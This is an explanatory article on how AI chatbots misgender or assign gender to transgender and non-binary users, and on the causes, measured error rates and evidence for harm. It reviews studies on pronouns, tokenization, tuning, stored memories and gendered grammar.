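# Misgendering and gendered responses by AI chatbots: effects on transgender and non-binary users

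## What misgendering by a chatbot is, and what the claim of harm involves

Misgendering means referring to or addressing a person with gendered words that do not match their gender identity. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on large language models, sometimes misgender their users. Some researchers and advocacy groups argue that this harms transgender and non-binary users in particular.

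In April 2025 a team at Apple asked Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash to make a short message funnier. The writer was about to marry someone called Kelsey and could not wait "to call her my wife". In Gemini's version, Kelsey had agreed "to make an honest man out of me". The original message did not give the writer's gender, so if a woman or a non-binary person wrote it, Gemini's version had them call themselves a man. Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, a collection of 640 English texts for testing this behaviour, attribute the mistake to an assumption that couples are heterosexual.

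### Terms

Gender identity is a person's inner sense of being a man, a woman, some combination of the two, or something else. A transgender (trans) person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a cisgender person has one that matches it. A non-binary person has a gender identity that is not solely man or woman. Some, but not all, non-binary people also call themselves trans.

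English marks gender mostly in third-person pronouns, titles such as "Mr" and nouns such as "wife". Many non-binary people use "they" for one person, as in "Sasha forgot their coat". Others use neopronouns, which are newer third-person pronouns such as xe/xem or ze/hir, as in "Sasha forgot xyr coat, so I posted it to xem." Gender identity alone doesn't determine a person's pronouns. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out that not every non-binary person uses "they", that some people who use "they" are not non-binary, and that some people use one set of pronouns at work and another elsewhere. A chatbot therefore has to guess a person's pronouns unless the text includes them.

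Names raise a similar problem. A deadname is a former name that a trans person no longer uses. Using it can hurt the person, and it can also reveal to others that they are trans. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) brought together trans and non-binary experts to list the ways a language model might do harm, and the experts were worried about this.

Kotek and colleagues distinguish misgendering from gendering, which means assigning a gender to a person when the text doesn't state one. The wedding message is a case of gendering, but whether it is also misgendering depends on who wrote it. A researcher can identify gendering by comparing the model's input with its output, but to establish misgendering, they have to know the person's gender, either from the text or from the person.

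Misgendering does not have to be intentional. Dev and colleagues count both accidental and deliberate cases, and Kotek, in a blog post about the Apple work, adds that a model can misgender someone without "knowing" it. Neutral words do not always solve the problem. A trans woman who has asked for "she" and keeps getting "they" may well take it as a refusal to call her a woman. Kotek and colleagues score neutral pronouns as correct, but they acknowledge this exception and say that their texts contain no case of it.

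### Gender dysphoria in two senses

"Gender dysphoria" can mean either a psychiatric diagnosis or a feeling, and people arguing about chatbots can easily confuse the two.

The diagnosis comes from the DSM-5-TR, the current edition of the manual that American psychiatrists use. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *What Is Gender Dysphoria*, an adult or adolescent qualifies when there is a marked incongruence between the gender they experience or express and the one assigned to them, lasting at least six months and showing itself in at least two of these six ways:

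- a marked incongruence between their gender and their sex characteristics
- a strong desire to be rid of those characteristics
- a strong desire for the sex characteristics of the other gender
- a strong desire to be of another gender
- a strong desire for others to treat them as that gender
- a strong conviction of having that gender's typical feelings and reactions

The diagnosis also requires clinically significant distress, or impairment in social life, work or another important area. Being trans does not meet the criteria by itself, and many trans people never do. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association replaced the label "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria", which moved the focus of the diagnosis from the person's identity to distress.

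Dysphoria is less tightly defined as a feeling. The Mayo Clinic describes it as distress that can arise when gender identity differs from the sex assigned at birth, and notes that some trans people have it at some point in their lives while others are at ease. The distress may concern the body, how other people see and treat a person, or both. Distress about how others see and treat a person can come on quickly. For example, a trans woman may feel worse for the rest of the afternoon after a stranger on the telephone calls her "sir".

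A single bad response from a chatbot can plausibly set off that quick kind of distress, but it cannot cause gender dysphoria as the manual defines it. The criteria describe an incongruence between a person's gender and the one assigned to them at birth, which existed before the conversation and has to persist for six months. Many such responses, added to similar treatment by people, might deepen the distress of someone who already has dysphoria. That is a weaker claim than causing dysphoria, and it needs its own evidence. A person can also be hurt, angry or tired after a chatbot gets their gender wrong without those feelings amounting to dysphoria, so a study that records only low mood has not measured dysphoria.

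### How a chatbot produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The chatbot adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. After "The nurse said that", a model might give "she" a probability of 50 per cent, "he" 15 and "they" 10 (the figures are invented). No step in this procedure looks up anyone's gender. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers then tune the model further, often by having people rate its replies and shifting it towards the ones they prefer. According to *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, stereotypes can enter at both stages, and tuning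 with human feedback is one place to correct them.

The user's message is only part of the text that the model continues. The company running the chatbot usually places standing instructions before the conversation, the user may add some ("I use they/them"), and many products store notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey about asking chatbots for personal advice, quotes a genderqueer user who liked that her assistant "knows my history/context". Stored notes can spare users from repeating their pronouns, but they can also lead the chatbot to keep using an old name. Models can also respond to hints. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes "implicit personalization", in which a model infers a user's background from details of the prompt and adjusts its answer to fit. A first name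 can be such a detail. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has tested ChatGPT with usernames such as Ashley and Anthony to see whether the name alone changes the answers.

### Three kinds of output

**Wrong words for the user.** A chatbot replying in English has relatively few chances to misgender the user, because "you" has no gender. It can happen when a reply contains a title or a gendered noun, as with the "honest man", or when the user wants a text about themselves in the third person, such as a short biography or a reference letter. One of the Apple team's texts was a first-person complaint by someone who had strayed into a national park while hunting. Asked to rewrite it as journalism, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote of a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden. The mistake is easier to make in some other languages. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025)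 explains that French adjectives and participles have to agree with the gender of the noun. A chatbot that tells a user in French that a book has captivated them may have to choose between *captivé* and *captivée*, so it can get their gender wrong in an ordinary sentence addressed to them.

**Wrong words for someone the user writes about.** In another of the Apple tests, the user's message consistently called a Mrs. Thompson "they", as in "they'll handle it". GPT-4o's rewrite used "she" outside the quotation marks but left "they" inside them. Ungless and colleagues also came across examples of deadnaming third parties when they tried out models before their workshops. The person misdescribed is usually not in the conversation and may never see it. A trans user writing about a partner or friend might be hurt on that person's behalf. A cisgender user might notice nothing and send the email,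 in which case any harm falls on the colleague who reads it. Both cases give the same evidence about the model's error, but the person who might be harmed differs, and only the trans user in the first case might give up on the chatbot as a result.

**Right pronouns, with a stereotype.** A response can avoid misgendering and still make an identity-based assumption, a claim about a person's life or troubles that rests only on the identity they have disclosed. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took posts by people in distress that mentioned no gender identity and added a one-sentence disclosure to the start of each. One post came from a suicidal person whom others had accused of seeking attention. When the post began with "I'm cisgender", the reply referred to "people in deep distress". When it began with "I'm trans", the same model's reply referred to people with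 "severe depression and gender dysphoria", although the writer had not mentioned dysphoria.

In a milder example, Ungless and colleagues asked a model for five storylines for a play about a transgender person called Alex, who uses he/him pronouns. All five plots were about Alex's identity. When they left out the word "transgender", none of the plots focused on his identity.

Assumptions of this kind are harder to judge than a wrong pronoun, which can usually be checked against what the person has asked for. Stigma does contribute to distress among trans people, and a response that suggests stigma as a possible cause might seem perceptive to one user and presumptuous to another. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation the post does not support could still be true of the person who wrote it.

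### From a bad response to a lost benefit

The claim that such responses harm users involves four steps: a chatbot produces the response, the user feels distress, the user disengages, and the user loses something the chatbot would have provided. Disengaging means using the chatbot less, using it for fewer purposes, or stopping altogether.

An undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT keeps misgendering me*, describes most of the chain. The poster had set their gender in ChatGPT and had two months without trouble before the chatbot began using female forms for them. After about ten days, they felt depressed and no longer felt like talking to it, though they had used it for support. The poster does not say whether they are trans. The post shows that a person can experience this sequence and describe it in those terms, but it cannot establish how common the sequence is or whether the misgendering,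 rather than something else in those ten days, lowered the poster's mood.

Each link needs its own evidence because each can fail while the others hold. If half of the users who receive a bad response feel distress, half of those disengage, and half of those lose something of value, then one in eight of the users who received the response experiences all three effects. The other seven may still be harmed, since distress is itself a harm, even in someone who keeps using the chatbot. Users can also disengage without feeling distress, either out of irritation or because they don't trust a chatbot that gets pronouns wrong to answer a medical question.

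Evidence about the output has to show how often models produce these responses, and under what conditions. Controlled tests can do this well, because the researcher chooses what information about a person the prompt includes and can check the reply against it. They are less useful for estimating how often real users meet the problem, which depends on what people ask for, the language they use and their settings. Test results also become outdated, and available models have changed a good deal since April 2025, when the Apple team produced its outputs.

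A claim that misgendering by a chatbot causes distress needs evidence from people. The most persuasive study would randomly assign trans and non-binary users to a response that misgenders them or to one that does not, and measure how they feel before and afterwards. The comparison group matters because many trans people already experience minority stress, the added stress of stigma, and may have been distressed before they opened the chatbot. To support a claim about dysphoria in particular, the study would have to measure dysphoria. An ethics board might reasonably object to this design. Without such an experiment, researchers have to rely on what users report, or reason from cases of misgendering by other people. An audit of chatbot outputs cannot show whether users are distressed, and Goel and colleagues state that theirs does not establish how users perceive the replies.

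To show that misgendering leads to disengagement, a study has to follow people who used a chatbot and then pulled back, and compare those it had misgendered with similar users it had not. Usage records over time would be better evidence than users' memories. People who never started are a separate group. Hobbs and colleagues quote a trans woman who had never used a chatbot and said the idea "horrifies" her, so her reluctance could not have come from being misgendered in a conversation with one. A gap in use between trans people and everyone else combines such never-users with those who left, and it doesn't separate the effect of misgendering from worries about privacy or a general dislike of AI. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly say that their survey cannot establish a direct causal link.

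The last link, lost benefit, depends on what the person does instead of using the chatbot. GLAAD suggests that someone preparing to come out could rehearse the conversation with a chatbot, and some of the people Hobbs and colleagues surveyed used one because they felt they had nobody else to ask. If a bad response drives away a user in that position, the loss could be serious. If the user calls a friend or sees a doctor who knows the subject, there may be no loss, and if the chatbot's advice would have been poor, staying away could leave them better off. Evidence for this link would have to compare how people fare with the chatbot and with the alternatives available to them.

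## Why language models get people's gender wrong

A language model can guess a gender that the text doesn't state, and the guess may be wrong, or it can get a stated gender wrong. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, counted the two separately. They had GPT-4o summarise invented meetings in 27 languages and asked native speakers to check the summaries. On average, 70 per cent of the summaries gave a participant a gender when the transcript contained no information about it, and 26 per cent got a specified gender wrong, for instance by calling a woman or a non-binary person "he".

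### Guessing from clues

When the text doesn't make a person's gender clear, any detail that often appeared near "he" or "she" in the training text can make one pronoun more probable than the other. In the wedding message to Kelsey, that detail was the partner's gender. Sitaram and colleagues mention first names and jobs. For example, a model may call a doctor "he".

A model's guess about a user's gender can also shape a reply that contains no gendered words, which leaves the user no wrong word to point to. In an interview with CTech, an Israeli technology news site, researchers described asking ChatGPT for financial advice for people in jobs done mostly by men or mostly by women. They compared jobs with similar incomes, such as construction worker and preschool teacher. When the job suggested a woman, they said, ChatGPT used simpler language and a more commanding tone ("invest" instead of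 "consider investing"). The wording of a prompt alone can also change the reply. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that prompts worded in ways more typical of women got shorter and less formal answers.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for these guesses inside three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In scripted conversations, a simulated user either stated their gender at the start or just said hello, then chatted for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some topics were neutral (bread, water) and others stereotypically male (beer) or female (clothing design). To find out what the model had inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's gender from the numbers inside the model.

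When users had not stated their gender, stereotyped small talk moved the models' internal guess towards the matching gender, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. Users would have had trouble discovering this, because no model named the stereotyped gender in more than 2 per cent of its answers to "What is my gender?"

Stating a gender helped, but the models didn't always keep to it. Llama's probe still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations when the small talk suggested a different gender from the one the user had stated. Gemma did worst with non-binary users, as its probe favoured the stereotyped gender over the stated one in every comparison. The conflict also affected Gemma's replies, raising the share that mentioned only the stereotyped gender by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points when users asked for advice or a story in which their gender mattered.

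This mechanism is not specific to trans people. A trans woman who introduces herself as a woman and then asks where to buy beer gives the model the same mixed clues as a cisgender woman who does so. However, the researchers could find no foods or hobbies stereotypically linked to non-binary people. A model that guesses from stereotypes will therefore tend to guess "man" or "woman", and a non-binary user's own statement of their gender is the only clue against that guess.

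Voice products add a clue to gender that users can't easily leave out, the sound of their voice. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, played 1,370 recordings to eight audio models. Each sentence came in a woman's and a man's voice, matched for accent and age range. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio declined to name the speaker's gender. The other seven models' accuracy ranged from 36 per cent, worse than chance, to 99 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pitch had a large effect. As the researchers electronically lowered the high voices, the models classed fewer and fewer of them as female.

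The guess affected other answers too. Asked to choose between pairs of jobs such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly twice the odds of choosing the male-typed job for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the same words came as text with a typical man's or woman's name attached, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for a man's name. The speakers all identified as female or male, and the results don't separate out trans speakers. But a model that relies on pitch would probably still class a trans woman with a low voice as a man, even if her written messages gave no such impression. Developers also have a reason to keep the ability, since several standard tests of audio models award points for recognising a speaker's gender.

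### Rare pronouns

A model is very unlikely to guess that a stranger uses neopronouns such as xe/xem, so its errors are more interesting when the person has already stated their pronouns. *MISGENDERED* (2023) told language models a person's pronouns and then had them fill in a missing pronoun. The models mostly failed with neopronouns and had trouble even with "they". A few worked examples in the prompt improved the results somewhat.

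"They" is one of the most common words in English, but it usually refers to several people. A model's training data contains far fewer sentences like "Sasha forgot their coat" than sentences that use "they" for a group. Neopronouns are rare in any use, which causes another problem before the model starts its computation.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbours that occur together most often, until the list is full. Frequent words such as "him" end up on the list whole, but rare ones don't, so the tokenizer splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xirself" into "x", "ir" and "self".

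*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 1.20 tokens per form for "he" and "she", against 1.87 for neopronouns. Fragments like "em" and "ir" appear in many unrelated words, and what the model learns about them mixes all those uses, so it is harder for the model to learn that "x" followed by "em" is a pronoun.

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether this leads to misgendering in four sizes of an open model called Pythia. In a typical test, they told the model that Casey uses he/him and had it fill in the missing word in a sentence about a fan who wants Casey's autograph. The smallest Pythia chose correctly 97 per cent of the time for "he", 72 per cent for "she" and less than 1 per cent for "xe". The largest did no better with "xe". The researchers also offered ungrammatical versions with a stray article or similar word before the pronoun, like "asked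 the xem for an autograph". For "xe", the models chose an ungrammatical version in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, so they were not treating it as a pronoun.

Models that made more grammatical errors with a pronoun also misgendered more, but this is only a correlation, and a pronoun's rarity would cause both problems anyway. An experiment in the same paper tested the cause more directly. The researchers further trained the smallest Pythia model on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed a tenth of the "he" and "she" pronouns to "xe". Accuracy on "xe" rose to 14 per cent with the ordinary tokenizer, and to 38 per cent when they first gave each form of "xe" its own token. The training text was the same, so the difference must come from how the ordinary tokenizer splits the pronoun. Their best variant, which was also trained on more "xe" text, reached 58 per cent.

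Splitting neopronouns into fragments explains part of the problem, but much of it remains after the repair. Splitting also can't explain errors with "they", which tokenizers keep whole. Pythia is much smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the team trained it on only one set of neopronouns.

### Gender tied to sex

Language models also learn which words tend to appear with "man" and "woman", including words for body parts. If a trans woman asks a chatbot to edit a note about her prostate examination, the word "prostate" may make the model more likely to use "man" or "he" for her, even if she has said she is a woman.

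*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) tested for this pattern in 16 openly available models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. The models ranged from 60 million to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is", using five conventionally male and five conventionally female characteristics. They then measured the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use.

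For every large model tested, the most likely ending was always "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama and Mistral models matched the conventional pairing in all ten cases. Across the 16 models, the association between sex and gender was also stronger in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.89), so training a bigger model on more text doesn't seem to weaken it.

Some of these results are unsurprising, because most people with a prostate are men and a model trained to predict text should reflect that. The model makes an error when it applies this pattern to someone who has stated a different gender. Frequency is a weaker excuse for another result. Hafner and colleagues compared the gender terms with 47 random nouns that make no sense in the sentence, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The larger Mistral model gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than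 the typical random noun, and the largest T5 did so even for "transgender" and "nonbinary". They take this as a sign that these models may not have learned that the words refer to people.

They also tested the reverse direction, using sentences that began with phrases like "The person who is transgender has" and ended with one of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the trans and non-binary terms made mental illnesses more likely relative to physical ones. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, was repeatedly among the strongest associations. An AI assistant for doctors built on such a model might be too quick to attribute a trans patient's physical symptoms to their mental health.

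These tests examined sentence endings in English only, and most of the models had not gone through the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The associations may or may not remain after that tuning.

### What tuning keeps and what it removes

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, compared Llama and Pythia models before and after two common kinds of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, and makes the reply that people preferred more probable and the other less probable.

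The team had the models continue sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and used a classifier to judge whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. They then measured how much more often this happened for trans and non-binary identities than for men and women. Applying both kinds of tuning widened this gap in three of the four models. In the larger Llama, it grew from 3.9 percentage points to 13.1. Preference optimisation alone narrowed the gap in three of the four, though only very slightly in one of them.

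In one of the paper's examples, the prompt begins by saying that a person called Gentle is living as an out and proud bigender person. The untuned Llama continued with a slow but important transition. After preference optimisation, the model described Gentle as "living a lie" and afraid of losing a job "if her bosses find out". The tuned version is bleaker, and it also uses "her" when nothing in the prompt called for that pronoun.

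A further test isolated the effect of tuning. The team took thousands of stigmatising sentences in two versions, one about a trans or non-binary group and one about men or women, and checked which version tuning had made relatively more probable. If tuning favoured neither group, that would be the trans or non-binary version about half the time. Instead, tuning favoured that version in 91.5 per cent of pairs for the larger Llama after both kinds of tuning, and clearly more than half the time in every other case but one.

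One possible explanation is the tuning data. The three preference datasets used to tune these models contained only about 1,300 examples with the trans-related terms the researchers searched for. Most came from Reddit, including arguments about trans athletes. The researchers also suspect that supervised fine-tuning contributes to the problem because it uses only the preferred replies, without the rejected ones for contrast, but they did not test this directly.

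*The Root Shapes the Fruit* measures negative portrayal and stigma, and a model could improve on pronouns while getting worse on both. Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to use better wording. GPT-4o Audio's refusal to guess a speaker's gender is a deliberate safeguard. In the Apple tests, GPT-4o rewrote one message about marrying a woman as news of a "local resident" who had announced "their engagement", which Kotek and colleagues count as the intended behaviour. But the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues probed had also gone through chat tuning. They rarely stated a guess when asked for one, but their internal numbers still contained it, so tuning may do more to hide the inference than to stop it.

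### Old names in stored text

A chatbot usually gets a deadname from text that somebody once typed. Suppose a user pasted in a CV two years ago under the name Daniel, now goes by Dana, and asks for a cover letter. If the product stored "Daniel", the model may well sign the letter with that name. It does this by continuing the text it was given, part of which is out of date, rather than by guessing.

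According to OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), the most common single entry in ChatGPT's memory was the user's name, and the chatbot had access to a name in about 15 per cent of the user's chats at that time. The memory feature could save a name that the user stated or one that came up in passing. The chatbot could also get a name from the user's instructions or a document in the conversation.

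The user may not be able to see where the name came from. In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers put a summary of earlier conversations in the model's standing instructions and told the model to use the summary without mentioning it. Dana could not tell from such a reply where "Daniel" came from.

A new name doesn't automatically erase the old one either. *TransMem* (2026), which proposes a way to store changes in what a user has said, notes that stored memories can become outdated and that it is hard to tell current facts about a person from old ones. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) points out that people can change their own name and pronouns, unlike the meaning of "cat", which is fixed by convention, so a good model would have to switch after as little as one example. But Dana's history may contain dozens of older documents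 that say "Daniel". Neither *TransMem* nor *Tailored to you* tests deadnames, and how often memory features bring them back is unknown.

### Languages that force a choice

As in French, a Spanish adjective describing the person addressed has to match their gender. "Are you ready?" is *¿Estás listo?* to a man and *¿Estás lista?* to a woman. In Hebrew, verbs and the word for "you" also change with the gender of the person addressed, so "you want" is *ata rotzeh* to a man and *at rotzah* to a woman. A chatbot writing in Hebrew therefore has to choose a gender for the user even in ordinary sentences, whereas most of its guesses about the user would not show in English.

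When a language's grammar marks gender, the model has to choose a form even if its developers never considered the question. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that replied in Urdu written in Latin letters. Nobody had given it a gender, but it referred to itself with *karungi*, the feminine form of "I will do". One woman found it easier to ask personal questions once she took it to be female. Urdu verbs require the same choice when the chatbot addresses the user.

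A user's grammar can also indicate their gender. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, needed two versions of its Hindi prompts because "I do" uses *kartā* for a man and *kartī* for a woman. A trans woman who writes *kartī* has indicated her gender without stating it outright. If the chatbot then addresses her with masculine forms, it contradicts information she has already given.

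For many non-binary users, standard grammar has no suitable form for them to write or for a chatbot to use in reply. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) leaves non-binary forms out of its work on Polish because they are not yet standardised. The usual default is the masculine. In the French answers collected for *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), *utilisateur*, the masculine word for "user", was among the most common masculine nouns used for people in general.

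Switching to "they", as English speakers can, often doesn't work in other languages. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each of 42 languages and dialects about guidelines for inclusive writing. Speakers of Turkish and Finnish had little to change because their languages are already largely neutral. A Russian speaker considered plural pronouns for one person very unnatural, German speakers disagreed over putting an asterisk inside nouns, and a Croatian speaker compared the exercise to fitting "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". Hebrew has a similar difficulty. VoxEU's *gender neutral language and gender disparities* recounts how Israel's college entrance exam switched in 2009 from addressing candidates in the masculine singular to the masculine plural, which counts as more neutral. But the plural "you" also has a feminine form, which the masculine leaves out, as The Forward's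 *Hebrew Needs ‘You’ To Be Gender-Neutral* explains.

Tests of models in such languages have mostly looked at how they describe other people. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used prompts in several languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Hausa. Models could report whether men or women usually do a given job in a country, but they included too many men when they wrote media texts in the local language. Sitaram and colleagues had native speakers check summaries, including some in Spanish but none in Hebrew or Hindi, and these were also about third parties. Neither study measured how often a chatbot uses the wrong forms when it speaks directly to a trans or non-binary user, the situation in which these languages create the most chances for error.

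## How often models misgender people

Published error rates for pronouns range from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model, the pronouns and the task. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model chooses a pronoun for a gap in a sentence. In a continuation test, it gets the opening of a text and writes what comes next. In a rewriting test, it rewrites a whole text in another style, and researchers compare the two versions. Fill-in-the-blank tests are the easiest to score, but few people use chatbots to fill in blanks.

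### Filling in a blank

A typical item in *MISGENDERED* stated that Aamari uses xe/xem, followed by the sentence "Could you lend it to ___?" The model's answer was whichever of 11 pronouns in the right grammatical form ("him", "her", "them", "xem" and so on) it gave the highest probability. Combining 50 sentence patterns and 500 first names with the pronouns and several ways of stating them produced 3.8 million items.

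The models of the time chose the correct pronoun in 75.9 per cent of cases for "he" and "she", 34.2 per cent for "they" and 7.7 per cent for neopronouns. Picking at random from the 11 options would be correct about 9 per cent of the time, so telling the models a person's neopronoun had essentially no effect. When a person used "he", the models were right almost three times as often if the name was typically a man's as if it was typically a woman's, as with a trans man who has kept his old first name.

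None of those models had more than about 7 billion parameters, and they are now several generations old. In July 2025, Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the exercise with five newer models for *Do They Understand Them?* (2025). GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both scored about 97 per cent overall. Claude was right every time with "xe" but only 90 per cent of the time with "he", so the old pattern of better results for "he" than for neopronouns had disappeared.

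DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, scored 28 per cent. But it also got "he" wrong in about four out of five cases, which suggests it had more trouble with the task itself than with gender. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised its overall score to 88.5 per cent.

Names still caused errors in a second task, in which the models read a sentence and chose whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When someone with a woman's name was called "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 42 per cent. The task is flawed because it treats pronouns as proof of gender and counts everyone who uses "xe" as non-binary. Still, the 42 per cent figure suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may misgender trans men whose names don't match their pronouns.

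### Continuing a text

Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, tested whether models writing freely kept to the pronoun they were given for a person. The researchers turned sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a community reference site, into 2,880 openings for the models to continue, such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film."

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, used the correct pronouns in 82 per cent of cases for "he" and "she", 46 per cent for "they" and 10 per cent for neopronouns. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT did so in 96, 95 and 74 per cent of cases, respectively.

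The older models also used "they" more consistently when the opening described a stranger ("the cellist in my orchestra") than when it gave a name. English speakers have long used "they" for people they don't know, and the models seem to have learned this usage. This puts non-binary people at a disadvantage in texts that name them, as biographies and reference letters normally do.

| Test | Model | he/she | they | neopronouns |
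|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, *MISGENDERED* | average of older models | 76% | 34% | 8% |
| Continuation, Ovalle and colleagues | GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| Continuation, Ovalle and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 96% | 95% | 74% |
| Blanks, Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Blanks, Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 99% | 98% |

The problem remains despite the results in the last two rows. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models openings from the Nonbinary Wiki set, each in 11 versions with different pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75 per cent and GPT-4o scored 73, although both had scored about 97 when filling in blanks.

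Free writing is harder because the model has no list of pronouns to choose from, but the scoring was also stricter. It counted every pronoun in the output, so a "she" that referred to another character lowered the score. Leaving out pronouns also lowered it, although repeating someone's name isn't misgendering. Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly largely because almost half of its continuations contained no pronouns. The missing 25 per cent is therefore not a misgendering rate, and the true rate for these models on this task was probably much lower.

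Some of the simplest tests also leave out a common difficulty, a second person with different pronouns. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses examples like this one. A technician, called "they", has had a bad day, and a customer, called "she", has slept well. The model must then refer to the person who finished the repair as "he", "she" or "they". A model that keeps track of the technician's pronoun answers "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians answers "he".

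In an earlier test of this kind, adding one sentence about a second person cut models' accuracy by 34 per cent, while human readers made almost no errors. Trinley and colleagues examined the internal workings of open models, mostly from 2024, and found all three tendencies in each. A weighted combination of the three predicted at least 91 per cent of the models' choices. Most emails and stories mention more than one person, so tests that mention only one probably overstate models' accuracy in use.

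### Rewriting whole texts

*ProText*, the Apple collection that includes the wedding message, comes closer to ordinary use. Kotek and colleagues paid 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 texts, most of them like messages, emails or notes. The average length was 66 words. Each writer received three specifications:

- how to refer to the main person: by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs.", or a family word such as "husband"
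- whether that word should sound male, female or neutral
- whether to call the person "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun at all

A model then rewrites the text, and a rule separates acceptable changes from errors. The rewrite may use pronouns that fit the gender cues in the original, use "they", or avoid pronouns. It is an error to add a gendered pronoun that the original lacked (gendering) or to change a gendered word so that it refers to a different gender (misgendering).

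One text is a message about a social worker who came to discuss funds for making a grandmother's house more accessible. It never uses a pronoun for the social worker. When told to make the message funnier, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the "Accommodation Inspector General graced us with her presence" and later mentioned "the nice lady".

The original has no pronoun or gendered noun for the social worker, only a job that many people associate with women. The rewrite added "her" when it could have said "their presence" or avoided the pronoun, so under the rule this is gendering. If the original had called the social worker "he", "her" would have been misgendering.

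A rewrite containing "the nice lady" but no "her" could have passed unless a human reviewer caught it, because the ban on additions mentions only pronouns and the researchers told their automatic grader to ignore nouns.

In late April 2025 the team ran all 640 texts through GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, once with an instruction for humour and once for a journalistic style. Misgendering stayed below 5 per cent when the original used "he" or "she". Both models often added "he" or "she" when the original used "they" or no pronoun, and did so more often with titles and family words than with names and jobs. Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have worked on gender bias about jobs in particular, because the standard bias tests concentrate on jobs.

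The pronouns that models added followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral words, they tended to use "he". But when Shan and colleagues had models continue sentences like "My friend is a doctor" across 80 jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 used "she" 72 per cent of the time, "he" 26 per cent and "they" 2 per cent. No model in that study used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. Developers may have corrected an old bias towards men by adding more women, which does little for non-binary people.

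The figure of under 5 per cent leaves out the texts that used "they", the pronoun of many non-binary people, where errors were common. If Mrs. Thompson really uses "they", GPT-4o's "she" was misgendering, but the figure doesn't count it. The figure also leaves out many trans people who use "he" or "she", because Kotek and colleagues excluded combinations that the writers found confusing, such as "mom" with "he", or a typically male name with "she". Only the job texts used a "he" or "she" that went against a stereotype. The two fill-in-the-blank studies suggest that models are more likely to misgender people whose names don't match their pronouns.

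Because the rule accepts neutral pronouns, it also passed cases where Gemini replaced "he" with "they", such as those of a male florist and a male hairdresser. Gemini did this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no gender stereotype.

A further 2.2 per cent of the data, or roughly 56 of the 2,560 outputs, contained errors that the main rates don't include. Some outputs gave a gender to the writer of the text, as with the hunter. Others turned one person into several, as when a neighbour named Mr. Jackson, referred to as "they" in the original, became "the Jacksons".

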